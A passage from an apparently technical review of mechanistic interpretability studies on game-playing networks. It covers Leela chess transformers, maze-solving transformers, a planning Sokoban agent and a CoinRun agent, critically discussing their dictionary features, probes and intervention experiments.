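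Sandmann and colleagues found such puzzles in several Leela networks, though BT4 was not among them. BT4's error on h7 also only partly fits their pattern. In their puzzles, the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one, but BT4's first choice here, fxg7, captures a knight and gives check. Lin and colleagues describe it as the more conservative option, which is questionable for such a forcing move. In 63.4% of the smaller network's puzzles, the right move remained the top choice until the last MLP. Reading BT4's preferred move after each layer would show whether the mating move also ranks first at an earlier layer before fxg7 overtakes it.

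### Whether different moves use different features

To see how much the pathways for different moves share, Lin and colleagues took the network's two most likely moves in each position and kept the 100 most influential features for each. They calculated the overlap between the two lists the same way He and colleagues did for Othello. The last column of the table converts each average overlap into an approximate number of shared features.

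| Positions | Overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident (probabilities at least 80 points apart) | 1.63% | 3 |
| Confused (at most 20 points apart) | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Random features | 0.17% | 0.3 |

The overlap is low but well above chance, and it is highest when the same piece could make both moves. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 processes candidate moves largely in parallel, with separate features for each.

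The figure for confident positions is less reliable than the others. If two probabilities are at least 80 points apart, the lower one can't exceed 10%, well below the 25% that Lin and colleagues prefer for reliable results. The list of "influential" features for such an unlikely move may contain a lot of noise, which would reduce its overlap with other lists.

The result also depends on how the paper ranks features as "influential". Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a feature that makes one move more likely makes the others less likely on average. In a position with only two legal moves, every feature that supported one would count against the other, so the moves' lists of supporting features would never overlap, while lists based on the size of the effect in either direction would overlap completely. The paper doesn't specify which ranking it uses. If it counts only supporting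 features, the low overlap is partly a result of the method.

Two more measures describe causal effects between features. Cohesion is the average effect that removing a feature has on a later one in the same pathway, and coupling is the average effect between features in different pathways. In confident positions, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was 1.8%. Cohesion was also higher than coupling in the other groups.

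This gap supports the idea of separate pathways, but part of it probably comes from where the features are. Features for a move tend to gather on its source and target squares, and features on the same square are more likely to affect each other because an MLP can only affect its own square until attention moves the result. Comparing each pathway with random features from the same squares would show how much of the cohesion is specific to the move. Percentage changes can also exaggerate effects on weak features, since a rise from 0.01 to 0.05 is a 400% increase.

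Lin and colleagues measured this gathering directly by adding up the features' effects on each square and calculating the share that falls on the source and target squares. In 1,000 positions, the share rose with depth and came close to 1 in the last layer. They point out that some rise is inevitable because the policy head reads only those two squares for each move. The more informative finding is that the share rises gradually over the layers instead of jumping at the end.

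### Pathways that include later moves

Another example traces a checkmate in two moves. White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives mate on h4. The pathway for the knight move includes a feature for the pawn's defence of g6 and a group of rook-attack features on h4, although the rook has not moved there yet. An attention feature in the last layer carries information about h4 to g6, where the policy head can use it. The trace recovers the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found in an earlier Leela network, and adds proposed meanings for the features involved.

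A defensive example has a similar structure. The enemy queen and rook threaten mate on h7, and BT4 moves a knight to guard that square. One attention feature records at h7 that the knight can defend it, and another carries this information to the knight's destination square.

In the hardest position, only a knight sacrifice on e5 keeps White's advantage. BT4 gives this move a probability of 42.7%, the highest of any move, while the 2100-rated player would have preferred a natural bishop move. The pathway includes features for opening a file for a rook, a later queen threat on f7 and a likely reply by Black. Lin and colleagues note that the pathway does not explicitly represent how the knights work together.

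They present these pathways without targeted edits like those in the main example. The interpretations are therefore closer to hypotheses, and people who already know why a move is good may easily read the right reasons into a diagram of 200 features. In a stricter test, players would predict from the pathway alone how the move's probability will change when a piece moves.

All the pathways come from one network, BT4. Lin and colleagues think the method could work on any transformer, but BT4 suits it unusually well because each token represents a fixed square and each move depends on two known tokens at the end of the network.

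### Chessformer's features

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) present this kind of architecture in *Chessformer* and argue that it makes networks stronger and easier to interpret. It has one token per square, a policy head that scores source and target squares, and attention that adapts to the geometry of the position. In Leela, it added more than 100 Elo over an earlier convolutional network. For their dictionary, though, they used an early version of Maia-3, a model that predicts human moves. The fully trained Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of them correctly.

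They trained a cross-layer transcoder on the MLPs of layers 3 and 4 (counting from 0). In an ordinary transcoder, a feature contributes only to the output of its own layer. Here, the features a₃ of layer 3 also help to reconstruct layer 4:

ŷ₃ = D₃₃a₃ and ŷ₄ = D₃₄a₃ + D₄₄a₄,

leaving out the constant offsets. If both MLPs add to the same concept, one feature can represent it, whereas separate transcoders might learn two near-copies. The three similar bishop features in BT4 illustrate the problem, though they are in attention layers, which this transcoder doesn't cover.

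The transcoder has 8,192 features and a reconstruction error of 1.6%. Monroe and colleagues give its sparsity as 0.90. If this is the share of inactive features, about 820 are active on each square, compared with 30 in BT4's transcoders. That would make a square's activity hard to interpret as a whole, even if many individual features are easy to understand.

Their sample is less selective than the list for BT4. They annotated the first 20 features in each layer, which is close to a random choice because the order is arbitrary, but they chose the two layers partly because early tests suggested that these were the most interpretable. The paper prints descriptions for 38 of the 40 features. It marks six as uninterpretable and one as only partly interpretable, which leaves 31, or 82%, with a proposed meaning. Two of those 31 descriptions give alternatives, such as "either a rook in the corner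 or a center pawn movement option".

Many feature descriptions depend on knowing which square is active. One feature marks a square where the player's knight can give check. Others mark an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, a square next to the enemy king that a pawn controls, and the square where a piece would block an enemy pawn. A researcher who saw only the positions that activated such a feature would have to guess which of several pieces or threats the positions shared. Monroe and colleagues report that some features were hard to interpret until they looked at the active squares.

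Monroe and colleagues suggest that earlier architectures don't naturally allow features to be located on single squares, but Poupart had already done this in a convolutional Leela network. The transformer adds attention, which shows which squares exchange information. The feature descriptions come from the positions where each feature was most active. Monroe and colleagues did not measure precision or recall or test what the features do, and they call their interpretability results preliminary.

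*fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight*, a later investigation of Maia-3, illustrates the risk of stopping there. Causal experiments had helped support the conclusion that one attention head detected knight forks, but more carefully designed tests contradicted it. The head mainly suppresses pointless knight moves, and it had looked like a fork detector because forks are among the knight moves it does not suppress.

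## Maze-solving transformers: features for single connections between cells

A list of the open connections between neighbouring cells describes a maze completely, so researchers know which facts a maze-solving network needs. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies, Edwards and colleagues found dictionary features for single connections in two small transformers. They switched these features on and off to test whether this changed the networks' routes.

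### Mazes and paths as text

The networks read each maze as text. Every cell of a 7×7 grid has its own token, such as (1,2). A connection takes four tokens: one cell, a linking symbol, the neighbouring cell and a semicolon. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, followed by the start and target cells. The networks then write the shortest path as a list of cells. If (1,2) connects to (1,3), and (1,3) connects to (2,3), the path from (1,2) to (2,3) is "(1,2) (1,3) (2,3)".

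The mazes have no loops, so only one route joins any two cells. Spies and colleagues trained the networks on 5×5 mazes in which every cell can be reached and on sparser 6×6 mazes. They placed these mazes inside the 7×7 grid so that the networks saw every cell token during training. A full 5×5 maze has 24 connections, which take up 96 tokens.

After training many networks, they studied the best one for each of two ways of representing a token's position in the text, and nicknamed the two networks Stan and Terry.

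| | Stan | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of position | Learned | Rotary |
| Layers | 6 | 6 |
| Numbers in the residual stream | 512 | 512 |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Parameters | 19.2 million | 19.0 million |
| Mazes solved | 96.6% | 94.3% |

Stan adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, which mixes information about where a token is with information about what it means. Terry's rotary method instead takes the vectors that attention compares and rotates each by an angle that depends on its position. Attention can then respond to the distance between two tokens without a position vector in the residual stream. Of the networks Spies and colleagues trained, only rotary ones could solve any mazes with more connections than the training mazes had.

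### Why probes were not enough

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023), trained linear probes to reconstruct the maze from the vector at a single token, the marker that opens the path. In the best network, probes at layer 2 could reconstruct nearly the whole maze. Part of this success is automatic because the outer walls are always present. On a 6×6 grid, they make up 24 of the 144 walls the probes have to predict.

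A network can represent a maze's walls and still produce paths that cross them. On 6×6 mazes without loops, this network reached the target 99.2% of the time, but only 84.0% of its paths crossed no walls. The maze became easier to read from the activations at the same stage of training that the network got better at solving mazes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues called this "suggestive but incomplete" evidence that the network uses the representation.

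Editing the activations along the probes' directions would have been a more direct test, but Spies and colleagues report that changing the network's behaviour this way had proved difficult in the earlier work. They used autoencoders, hoping to separate each connection from anything else that a probe's direction might pick up.

### Finding the features with decision trees

Spies and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2,048 features on each network's residual stream after the first layer. On average, about 28 features were active per token in Stan and 21 in Terry. To prevent dead features, they used ghost gradients, which train inactive features to reduce the error that the active ones leave.

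Replacing the activations with their reconstructions left the average token error unchanged to two decimal places, at 6.35 for Stan and 8.18 for Terry. Setting the activations to zero raised the error to 8.61 for Stan but only to 8.52 for Terry, so this is a weak test for Terry. The paths themselves are better evidence, and they stayed the same when the researchers used the reconstructions.

To find the feature for a connection, the researchers first compared the features active in mazes with and without it. This worked for only some connections, because the relevant features changed by different amounts and many other features changed at the same time. For example, opening a wall can create a shorter route, so features related to the path may change along with the feature for the new connection.

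They then trained a decision tree for each connection to predict, from the strengths of all the dictionary features at a semicolon, whether the connection was present. Each tree was trained on 10,000 examples, half with the connection and half without. Training selects the features and cut-offs that best separate the two groups, so the features a tree uses are the ones that carry the information. Zhang's Othello trees did the reverse, predicting a feature from facts about the board.

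In Terry, one feature was enough for each connection. In Spies and colleagues' example tree, this feature predicts the connection almost perfectly. The features are specific, since they are almost always exactly zero at semicolons that follow other connections.

In Stan, the trees used two features per connection. One was specific to the connection, and the other was feature 1422, a general semicolon feature that appeared in the trees for every connection. Spies and colleagues call this a compositional code and found it again when they trained a second autoencoder on Stan. They suspect it arises because Stan doesn't fully separate the maze from information about position.

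This code might also explain why editing with probes had failed. Suppose s is the direction of a specific feature, g is the perpendicular direction of the general one, and a probe learns the direction s + 0.5g. Using the probe to move the activations 4 units along s would also move them 2 units along g, adding the connection but disturbing the general feature. The explanation is plausible, but Spies and colleagues don't report editing Stan or Terry with probes for comparison. In Terry, where each connection has a single direction, a probe trained at the same semicolon might have worked just as well.

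They argue that autoencoders are generally better than probes for this kind of work because autoencoders require no assumptions about what the network represents. Training the dictionary requires no such assumptions, but choosing the features does, since each decision tree needs examples labelled by connection. The 7×7 grid has only 84 possible connections, so even if each had its own feature, these features would make up about 4% of the dictionary. The most common type of feature in both networks was more distributed and harder to interpret.

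### An easy case for a dictionary

Terry's clean features contrast with Huben's result on Othello, where few features matched a single square. One likely reason is that each vector in an Othello network has to describe all 64 squares at once, and sparsity then favours features that combine several squares. The vector at a semicolon in the maze description has only one connection to represent, the one just before it.

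Training a dictionary on the token that marks the start of the path would be a harder test. The earlier probes recovered the whole maze from that token, so its vector may encode dozens of connections. The dictionary might learn features for corridors or common groups of connections, and the decision trees might then need many features to identify a single connection.

### How attention builds the features

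Spies and colleagues also worked out how connection information reaches the semicolon. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight attention heads and all four of Terry's attend from each semicolon to the tokens one and three places earlier, which are the two connected cells. As in the Othello circuit, each head's contribution depends on its attention share and its copying matrix. Adding these contributions over the heads and the two cells gives a predicted direction for the connection.

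Stan's heads divide the cells like the colours of a chessboard. One head mainly copies cells whose row and column numbers add up to an even number, and the other two mainly copy those with an odd sum. Neighbouring cells are always in different groups, so different heads can copy the two ends of a connection. For the connection between (1,2) and (1,3), the even head copies (1,3) and the odd heads copy (1,2).

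The predicted directions closely matched Stan's dictionary features, but only after the researchers subtracted 0.6 times the general semicolon direction from each specific one. They chose 0.6 to give the best match, which makes the agreement slightly less impressive, although they used the same number for every connection.

In a second test, which did not depend on matching directions, Spies and colleagues took each connection, replaced one head's output at the semicolon with its average over 500 examples without that connection, and measured how much the dictionary feature changed. In Stan, the even head mainly affected features for one set of connections and the odd heads affected others, as expected from the cells they copy. In Terry, replacing the heads also changed the features, but without a clear pattern. Terry therefore produces its features through a more complicated mechanism than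 Stan does, although the features themselves are simpler.

The close match in Stan leaves open whether the features represent connections or pairs of cells. If a connection's direction is roughly the sum of two cell vectors, the network's basic units at this point may be cells rather than connections. As with the line of Othello discs, the sparsity penalty favours one combined feature over separate ones, so the autoencoder would learn connection features even if the network had only copied two cells to the same place. The pair still identifies the connection, because each semicolon follows only one connection.

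### Adding and removing a connection

To test whether the networks use these features, Spies and colleagues edited them in 200 mazes for each connection. To add a connection, they set its feature to the highest value it had reached in a small dataset, and to remove one, they set it to zero. They made each change at every semicolon and counted it as a success if the network then behaved as though the maze had changed. They included only mazes that the network solved correctly before the edit.

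In one example, Terry receives a maze with a wall between (1,2) and (1,3). With the unedited reconstruction, it follows the original route. When the researchers switch on feature 250, which represents a connection between those two cells, Terry takes a new route through the wall, even though the maze text is unchanged. A random disturbance would be unlikely to produce exactly this route, so the example is good evidence that the feature has the proposed meaning.

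Across all the connections, adding worked more reliably than removing in Terry. In Stan, adding worked in 35% of cases, and removing never worked. But Stan's removal failures are not evidence about the features, because the removal test used mazes that Stan could not solve even without the intervention.

A maze without loops has only one route to the target, so removing a connection on that route leaves no solution. The removal test therefore needs a maze with an extra connection that provides a second route. This made the list of connections longer than any in Stan's training data. Even one extra connection moves the start, target and path four positions later, where Stan's learned position vectors may be unsuitable. In one 6×6 maze, Stan's attention heads also began attending to the previous connection's cells after about position 100, just beyond the 96 tokens that a full 5×5 maze needs.

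The successful additions are more surprising for the same reason, since Stan fails if the text lists too many connections but can sometimes use an extra one that exists only as a feature. Spies and colleagues conclude that Stan's maze-solving ability extends at least partly beyond the number of connections it saw in training, but that the position vectors prevent it from using this ability on longer text.

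Stan still failed to use the added connection 65% of the time. One reason may be that the researchers had to add it at semicolons that already represented other connections. If Stan represents connections as sums of cells, adding (1,2)–(1,3) at the semicolon for (0,2)–(0,3) would put four cells there that form a square, and later layers might not be able to determine which pairs are connected.

The strength of the edit also matters. Setting every added feature to 10 was usually less effective than setting each one to its own maximum. For the connection between (4,4) and (4,5), Terry's feature reaches about 4.7 in the examples that activate it most, while Stan's reaches 12.0. A value of 10 is more than twice the feature's normal maximum in Terry but below it in Stan.

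### Why removal might be harder

Spies and colleagues suggest that transformers may rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. The evidence for this difference comes only from Terry, because the removals in Stan were not a fair test, and the experiment's design could explain the difference in two other ways.

First, adding a connection changed far more of the network's activity than removing one. To add a connection, the researchers switched on its feature at every semicolon, which could be more than 20 places, but a normal connection has an active feature at only one. Switching on the feature at a single semicolon would be a fairer comparison.

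The removed connection also remained in the text. Setting its feature to zero erased the information at the semicolon, but the two cell tokens were still next to the linking symbol, so later layers could have read the connection from them. Adding a connection doesn't have this problem, because the network needs only one convincing sign that the connection exists. Editing the cell tokens along with the semicolon would show whether they provide a backup.

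### A model of the maze, but not of the search

Spies and colleagues define a world model as a representation that preserves the structure of the environment and has a causal effect on behaviour. Terry's features meet both criteria, since each one corresponds to a connection and adding the feature can change the route in the expected way. This is stronger evidence of a world model than the earlier probes provided.

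The representation is also fairly simple. The text lists every connection, and the first layer only has to gather each pair of cells in one place. An Othello network, by contrast, has to work out which discs have flipped, because the list of moves doesn't include flips. The hard part of solving a maze is finding the route, which presumably happens in the five layers after the dictionary. Spies and colleagues did not look in those layers for features that represent dead ends, distances to the target or the next few steps of the path.

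It's also unclear how much of the contrast between Stan and Terry comes from how they encode position, because there was only one network of each kind and the two had different numbers of attention heads. A second autoencoder showed that Stan's two-part code was not an accident of dictionary training, but it would take a second network of the same kind to rule out chance in Stan's own training.

Both networks are small and learned from solved mazes rather than by exploring for a reward. An agent trained by reward on images of mazes would have to discover the walls for itself, so it might represent them differently. Text format can also affect how well a model solves mazes. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model, solved 86% of 5×5 mazes written as lists of connections but only 34% of those drawn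 as grids of characters. They tested only the models' answers, so their results don't show what changed inside the models. Training a network like Terry on mazes drawn as character grids would show whether single-connection features depend on text that lists connections one at a time.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) later found that an eight-layer transformer trained on the steps of solved Sudoku puzzles organised information by row, column and box, the groups to which Sudoku's rules apply, instead of by cell. Individual neurons in the last MLP detect when only one digit is possible in a particular cell and make the network more likely to write that digit. The grouping by row, column and box is another reason to look beyond the units in the text. The maze study's decision trees looked only for connections, so they could not have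 found a similar representation of larger units such as corridors or junctions.

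## A Sokoban agent whose channels were clearer than its dictionary features

The maze transformers learned from written examples of solved mazes. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that learned to find routes from reward alone. They trained sparse autoencoders on it and found that every feature they could interpret was already present in one of the network's own channels, usually in a more accurate form.

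### The game and the agent

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid of walls and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The levels in this study are 10×10, including an outer wall, with four boxes and four targets. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point each time it pushes a box onto a target. It loses 1 point each time it pushes a box off a target and 0.1 per step.

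The network follows a design by Arthur Guez and colleagues and has 1.29 million parameters. It consists mainly of three convolutional layers with memory, and it runs through them three times before each move. Each layer keeps a hidden state with 32 channels, so it holds 32 numbers for every square. After two billion steps of training, the agent solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones. Making it wait six steps before its first move raised its success rate on the medium-difficulty levels to 81.3%. This benefit from extra computation is one reason to suspect the agent plans.

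Linear probes provided more direct evidence. Bush, Chung and colleagues developed the method on a similar agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They ran the agent to the end of a level, then labelled each square at each step with the direction in which the agent next pushed a box off it, or "never" if it didn't do so again. The directions that the probes decode across all the squares usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar probe on their own agent, and it reached an F1 of 86.4%. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) later used the same method to read plans in other recurrent Sokoban agents.

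### Dictionary features against single channels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a separate TopK autoencoder for each layer, treating the 32 channel values at each square as one training example. They tried k = 4, 8, 12 and 16, and dictionaries with 16, 32 or 64 times as many features as channels (512 to 2,048 features). They considered only dictionaries that explained more than 90% of the variance, and chose among them by looking for interpretable features. The features they published come from a last-layer dictionary with k = 8.

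They compared each feature with the matching channel. They also trained a linear probe on all the channels to predict the agent's next move. The table gives the F1 scores as percentages.

| Fact | Single channel | Dictionary feature | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move is up | 91.7 | 84.1 | 91.7 |
| Next move is down | 88.8 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| Next move is left | 85.1 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Next move is right | 91.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
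| Target square | 97.8 | 98.0 | |
| Empty target, or box not on a target | 92.8 | 90.7 | |
| Target with a box on it | 93.0 | 91.6 | |

The dictionary features trail the channels by an average of 5.9 points on the four next-move facts and match them on target squares, even though the dictionary offered at least 512 candidates for each fact and the layer only 32. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that, for the next-move features, the autoencoder made the network harder to interpret.

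The dictionary's four next-move features do worse than the channels only because they miss more cases. Their average precision is about 96%, slightly above the channels' 94%, but their average recall is 74%, compared with 85%. The TopK rule may be one cause, since it sets a feature to zero whenever eight others are stronger. The dictionary may also have split "the next move is up" into several features for different situations, which a combined score such as board reconstruction would have revealed.

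The dictionary was clearer than the channels in one respect. A single channel represents the last two facts in the table, with positive values for unsolved targets and boxes and negative values for solved ones. Dictionary features can't be negative, so the autoencoder learned a separate feature for each fact.

The autoencoder also led the researchers to discover that the last layer represents the next move on individual squares. The network's output layers accept only 10×10 boards, so Taufeeque and colleagues used this finding to replace them with a simple rule that combines next-move probes from all the squares. The modified agent solved 59 of 480 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions.

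### Reading the plan from the channels

None of the seven facts concerns the agent's plan beyond its next move. In a follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the same agent by hand and sorted them into groups.

| Group | Channels | What the activity on a square indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in a particular direction |
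| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in a particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action, at the agent | 4 | The agent's next move |
| Next action, whole board | 4 | The same move, copied to every square |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups make up the 59 "path channels", which hold the plan. If a box-right channel is active on three squares in a row, the plan is to push a box rightward across all three. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others the next 10 to 50, which lets the network store two planned moves for the same square. If one box will cross the square to the right and another will later cross it downwards, a long-term channel holds the second move until the agent has made the first.

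The four next-move channels from the earlier comparison copy the chosen move to the whole board just before the output layers use it. The comparison therefore tested the dictionary mainly on the network's final decision, not on the plan that led to it.

To check that the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the values that a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the latest observation. On medium-difficulty levels, erasing the path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so group size alone doesn't explain the difference.

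The 10.5% suggests that the other channels may also hold some of the plan, and a separate check supports this. The researchers predicted each channel's activity from the objects on the board and the agent's future moves. For the unlabeled channels, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.40 with the real activity, compared with 0.16 for predictions from the objects alone.

### Interventions and probes

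Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels to make the agent choose a different move, and tested this on 10,000 moves. Editing the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for editing along the directions of the box probe. Editing the agent-movement channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the agent probe. The margins of error for the two box results overlap, so only the agent-movement channels show a clear advantage over the probe. Their success rate is fairly low because they affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves of both kinds.

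The researchers' explanation is that the probes give weight both to channels that control the plan and to channels that only correlate with it, so a probe edit also changes channels unrelated to the intended move.

Probe edits can work much better in other tests. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which their agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Editing the last layer along their probes' directions made the agent take the long walking route in 98.8% of attempts and push the box the long way in 80.6%. These edits continued over many steps in levels designed to offer a clear alternative, whereas the 10,000 moves came from ordinary levels where the alternative might be bad.

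### How the network extends a route

Once the channels have known meanings, the weights between them become easier to interpret. A convolution connects two channels through a 3×3 grid of weights, which determines how activity on one square affects the squares around it. Taufeeque and colleagues used these weights to explain how the agent builds a plan.

1. The network activates path channels next to boxes and targets.
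2. In the box-right channels, some weights copy activity one square to the right, which extends a route forwards from a box. Others copy it one square to the left, which extends a route backwards from a target. Weaker weights connect different directions and allow turns.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along the route, erasing it so that another can develop.
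4. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so the strongest direction wins.

To test the third step, the researchers changed negative values to positive ones when part of a plan was about to fade. In the long-term channels, this kept the neighbouring part of the plan active in 85.1% of cases. In the short-term channels, it worked in only 48.9%, possibly because negative values there also help choose between directions.

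Studying the weights also helped the researchers address a failure on large boards, where activity fades before a route is complete. When they multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, the largest zig-zag level the agent could solve grew from 15×15 to 25×25.

A dictionary would have made this analysis harder. Two sets of 512 features have about 262,000 pairs to examine, compared with 1,024 for two sets of 32 channels, and the reconstruction error would leave part of the activations unexplained by any feature. Even with channels, the account is incomplete. The clean patterns come from averaging many sets of weights, many of which look different individually. Taufeeque and colleagues also can't explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes.

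### Gates that act on one channel at a time

One likely reason for the readable channels lies in how the network updates its memory. For each square and channel, it computes

c_new = f × c_old + i × j and

h = o × tanh(c_new).

Here c is an internal memory, h is the hidden state, and tanh squeezes its input between −1 and 1. The other four numbers are gates, which the network computes from all the channels on the square and its neighbours. This mixes the channels, but the multiplications that follow act on each channel separately.

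Suppose the network used two channels to store fact A as (1, 1) and fact B as (1, −1). If only A is true and the gates multiply the channels by 0.9 and 0.1, the result is (0.9, 0.1). This equals 0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.4 × (1, −1), so the gates have created a false signal for B. Equal gates would avoid this, but then the network couldn't keep one fact while deleting the other. If each fact has its own channel, a gate can change A without affecting B.

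The agent uses gates in this selective way. In the example of two boxes crossing the same square, the short-term channel for the first push closes a gate in the short-term channel for the second. The gate opens after the first push, and the later move passes from the long-term channel to the short-term one. If the two directions shared a channel, closing that gate would block both. Replacing any one of the gates i, j or o with its average left the agent unable to solve a single level, while doing the same to f reduced performance by only 2.7%.

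Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels in four other networks of the same design, each trained from a different random start, so the alignment with channels is not an accident of one training run. In each network, an automatic method identified 28 to 36 channels that predicted future moves of the boxes or the agent with an AUROC above 0.95.

Gates can't be the only cause of readable channels, though. Leela Zero has no such gates, and one of its channels carried most of the effect of a ladder breaker. Like gates, its ReLUs act on each channel separately, as do the nonlinearities in language models, where recent work claims that many neurons are readable. A better test of the gates would use the agent without memory that Taufeeque and colleagues trained for comparison. That agent also represents a plan, since a box-direction probe on it had an F1 of 84.5%. If far fewer of its single channels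 predicted box moves, that would suggest gates add something beyond what ReLUs do.

### Other reasons the dictionary did badly

The pressure towards superposition depends on the number of facts per channel, so the small number of channels is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Taufeeque and colleagues used 17 facts about each square to check their labels, five for the objects on it and 12 for future moves, and the network has 96 channels. It has so much duplication that it has little need for superposition. For example, it uses six channels for pushing a box to the right, partly because passing a plan through several layers spreads it across the board faster.

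For next moves, single channels carried nearly all the information that a probe could use. Combining all 32 channels in a layer raised the average F1 only from 89.3% to 90.2%, which rules out the possibility that the network gave each of these facts its own direction across all the channels. The network could have done so even with spare room, and a dictionary would then have been clearer than the channels.

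Sparsity may then have made the features less clear. With k = 8, a dictionary can copy at most eight channels on each square. If more than eight have important values, it has to drop some or combine several in one feature. The autoencoder could therefore reconstruct the layer well and still mix channels that were already clear.

A dictionary trained on single squares also can't have a feature for a whole route, but it could have features for the individual steps. Bush and colleagues found that probes given one square's activations did almost as well as probes given a 3×3 block, so most of the information about each step is available at a single square. The published features may lack these steps because of the layer the dictionary was trained on. Of the 20 box-movement channels, 16 are in the first two layers, and the last layer has none for pushing a box down.

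The network's spatial layout may also have caused problems. Many channels store information about a square one or two positions away from that square, and the shift differs between channels. In the last layer, the channel for pushing a box up is shifted by one row and one column, while the channel for pushing a box left is shifted by one column. The 32 numbers at one location therefore describe several different squares. The researchers corrected for these shifts when they scored features and interpreted channels, but the autoencoder received the uncorrected numbers.

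The researchers chose features by eye, so the claim that channels already contained every interpretable feature applies only to the features they recognised. A feature that activates on every target, or across the whole board before a move to the right, is easy to recognise on a picture of the board. A feature for a particular combination of walls and planned pushes would be much harder to spot, and it might have no equivalent among the channels.

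A program could check the rest by scoring every feature in all three layers against the 17 facts and their combinations. The most useful channels to examine would be the 50 that Taufeeque and colleagues either couldn't label or found to combine several directions, since a dictionary might still make those clearer.

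## Procgen, gridworld and other small reinforcement-learning policies

Researchers had found a policy with interpretable channels before the Sokoban agent. In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorisation to an agent that plays the video game CoinRun, and most of the components they obtained were close to single channels. A few researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders on agents for other small games. These studies usually cover one game each and describe a handful of features in detail.

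### Object detectors in a CoinRun agent

In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps through a randomly generated level, avoiding enemies, buzzsaws and lava, to reach a coin at the far end. The network receives a 64×64 colour image with the agent's speed shown in one corner. It outputs a probability for each of nine actions, along with a value, its estimate of future reward. The coin is the only reward, so the value is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level.

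Hilton and colleagues took their detectors from the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels.

1. They let the agent play and saved a few thousand widely spaced frames.
2. They put the activations in a table with one row for each location in each frame and one column per channel, and factorised it into 16 parts.
3. For each part, they looked at the patches of image where it was strongest and wrote a label by hand.

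The labels include a coin, a buzzsaw, the left edge of a box and the right end of a platform. Some cover more than one kind of object, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The coin direction also responds to the speed display in the top left corner. Coins never appear in the left half of the image, so the network can use one direction for both without ambiguity. A dictionary trained on single locations would have trouble telling the two apart, as with the top row of Leela Zero's board.

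To find out which objects matter to the agent, the researchers calculated how much each activation contributes to the value. If F(a) is the value that the rest of the network computes from the layer's activations a, the contribution of activation aᵢ is

aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα.

This averages the value's sensitivity to aᵢ as all the activations grow together from zero to their actual levels. The contributions add up exactly to F(a) − F(0). Suppose F = a₁a₂ and the activations are 2 and 3, so the value is 6. Multiplying each activation by its sensitivity at the end point gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. Using the average sensitivity instead gives 3 for each, or 6 in total.

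Factorising these contributions worked better than factorising the activations because it favours objects that affect the output. Contributions can be negative, so the researchers put the positive and negative amounts in separate rows. Using only four parts gave detectors for buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right. The same calculation works for the probability of any action, but the published analysis concentrates on the value.

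The analysis explained some of the agent's errors. In one frame, the estimated value jumped from 95% to 98% because a yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network detected the crouching agent as a buzzsaw. But a feature's contribution to the value sometimes had the wrong sign. Hilton and colleagues suspect this happens because some objects appear together. For example, if coins and long walls both mark the end of a level, the network can add 1% to the value for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result.

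### Making the agent blind to an object

The researchers then edited the network so that later layers could not read a chosen part. If v is the part's direction, the edit replaces the activations a at each location with

a − v(v·a)/‖v‖².

They built this into the next layer's weights. Because v was close to a single channel, the edit was almost the same as disconnecting that channel. They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels.

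| Cause of failure | Original | Blind to buzzsaws | Blind to enemies moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Other or several | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

The edits are among the most specific in the work on game-playing networks. The main side effect was more collisions with enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can turn round. The buzzsaw edit only partly blinded the agent, however. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the image, the original agent hit one in 32.20% of levels, and the edit produced about 39% of that effect. Repeating the edit raised this to at most about 50% before other abilities suffered. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the factorisation did not capture.

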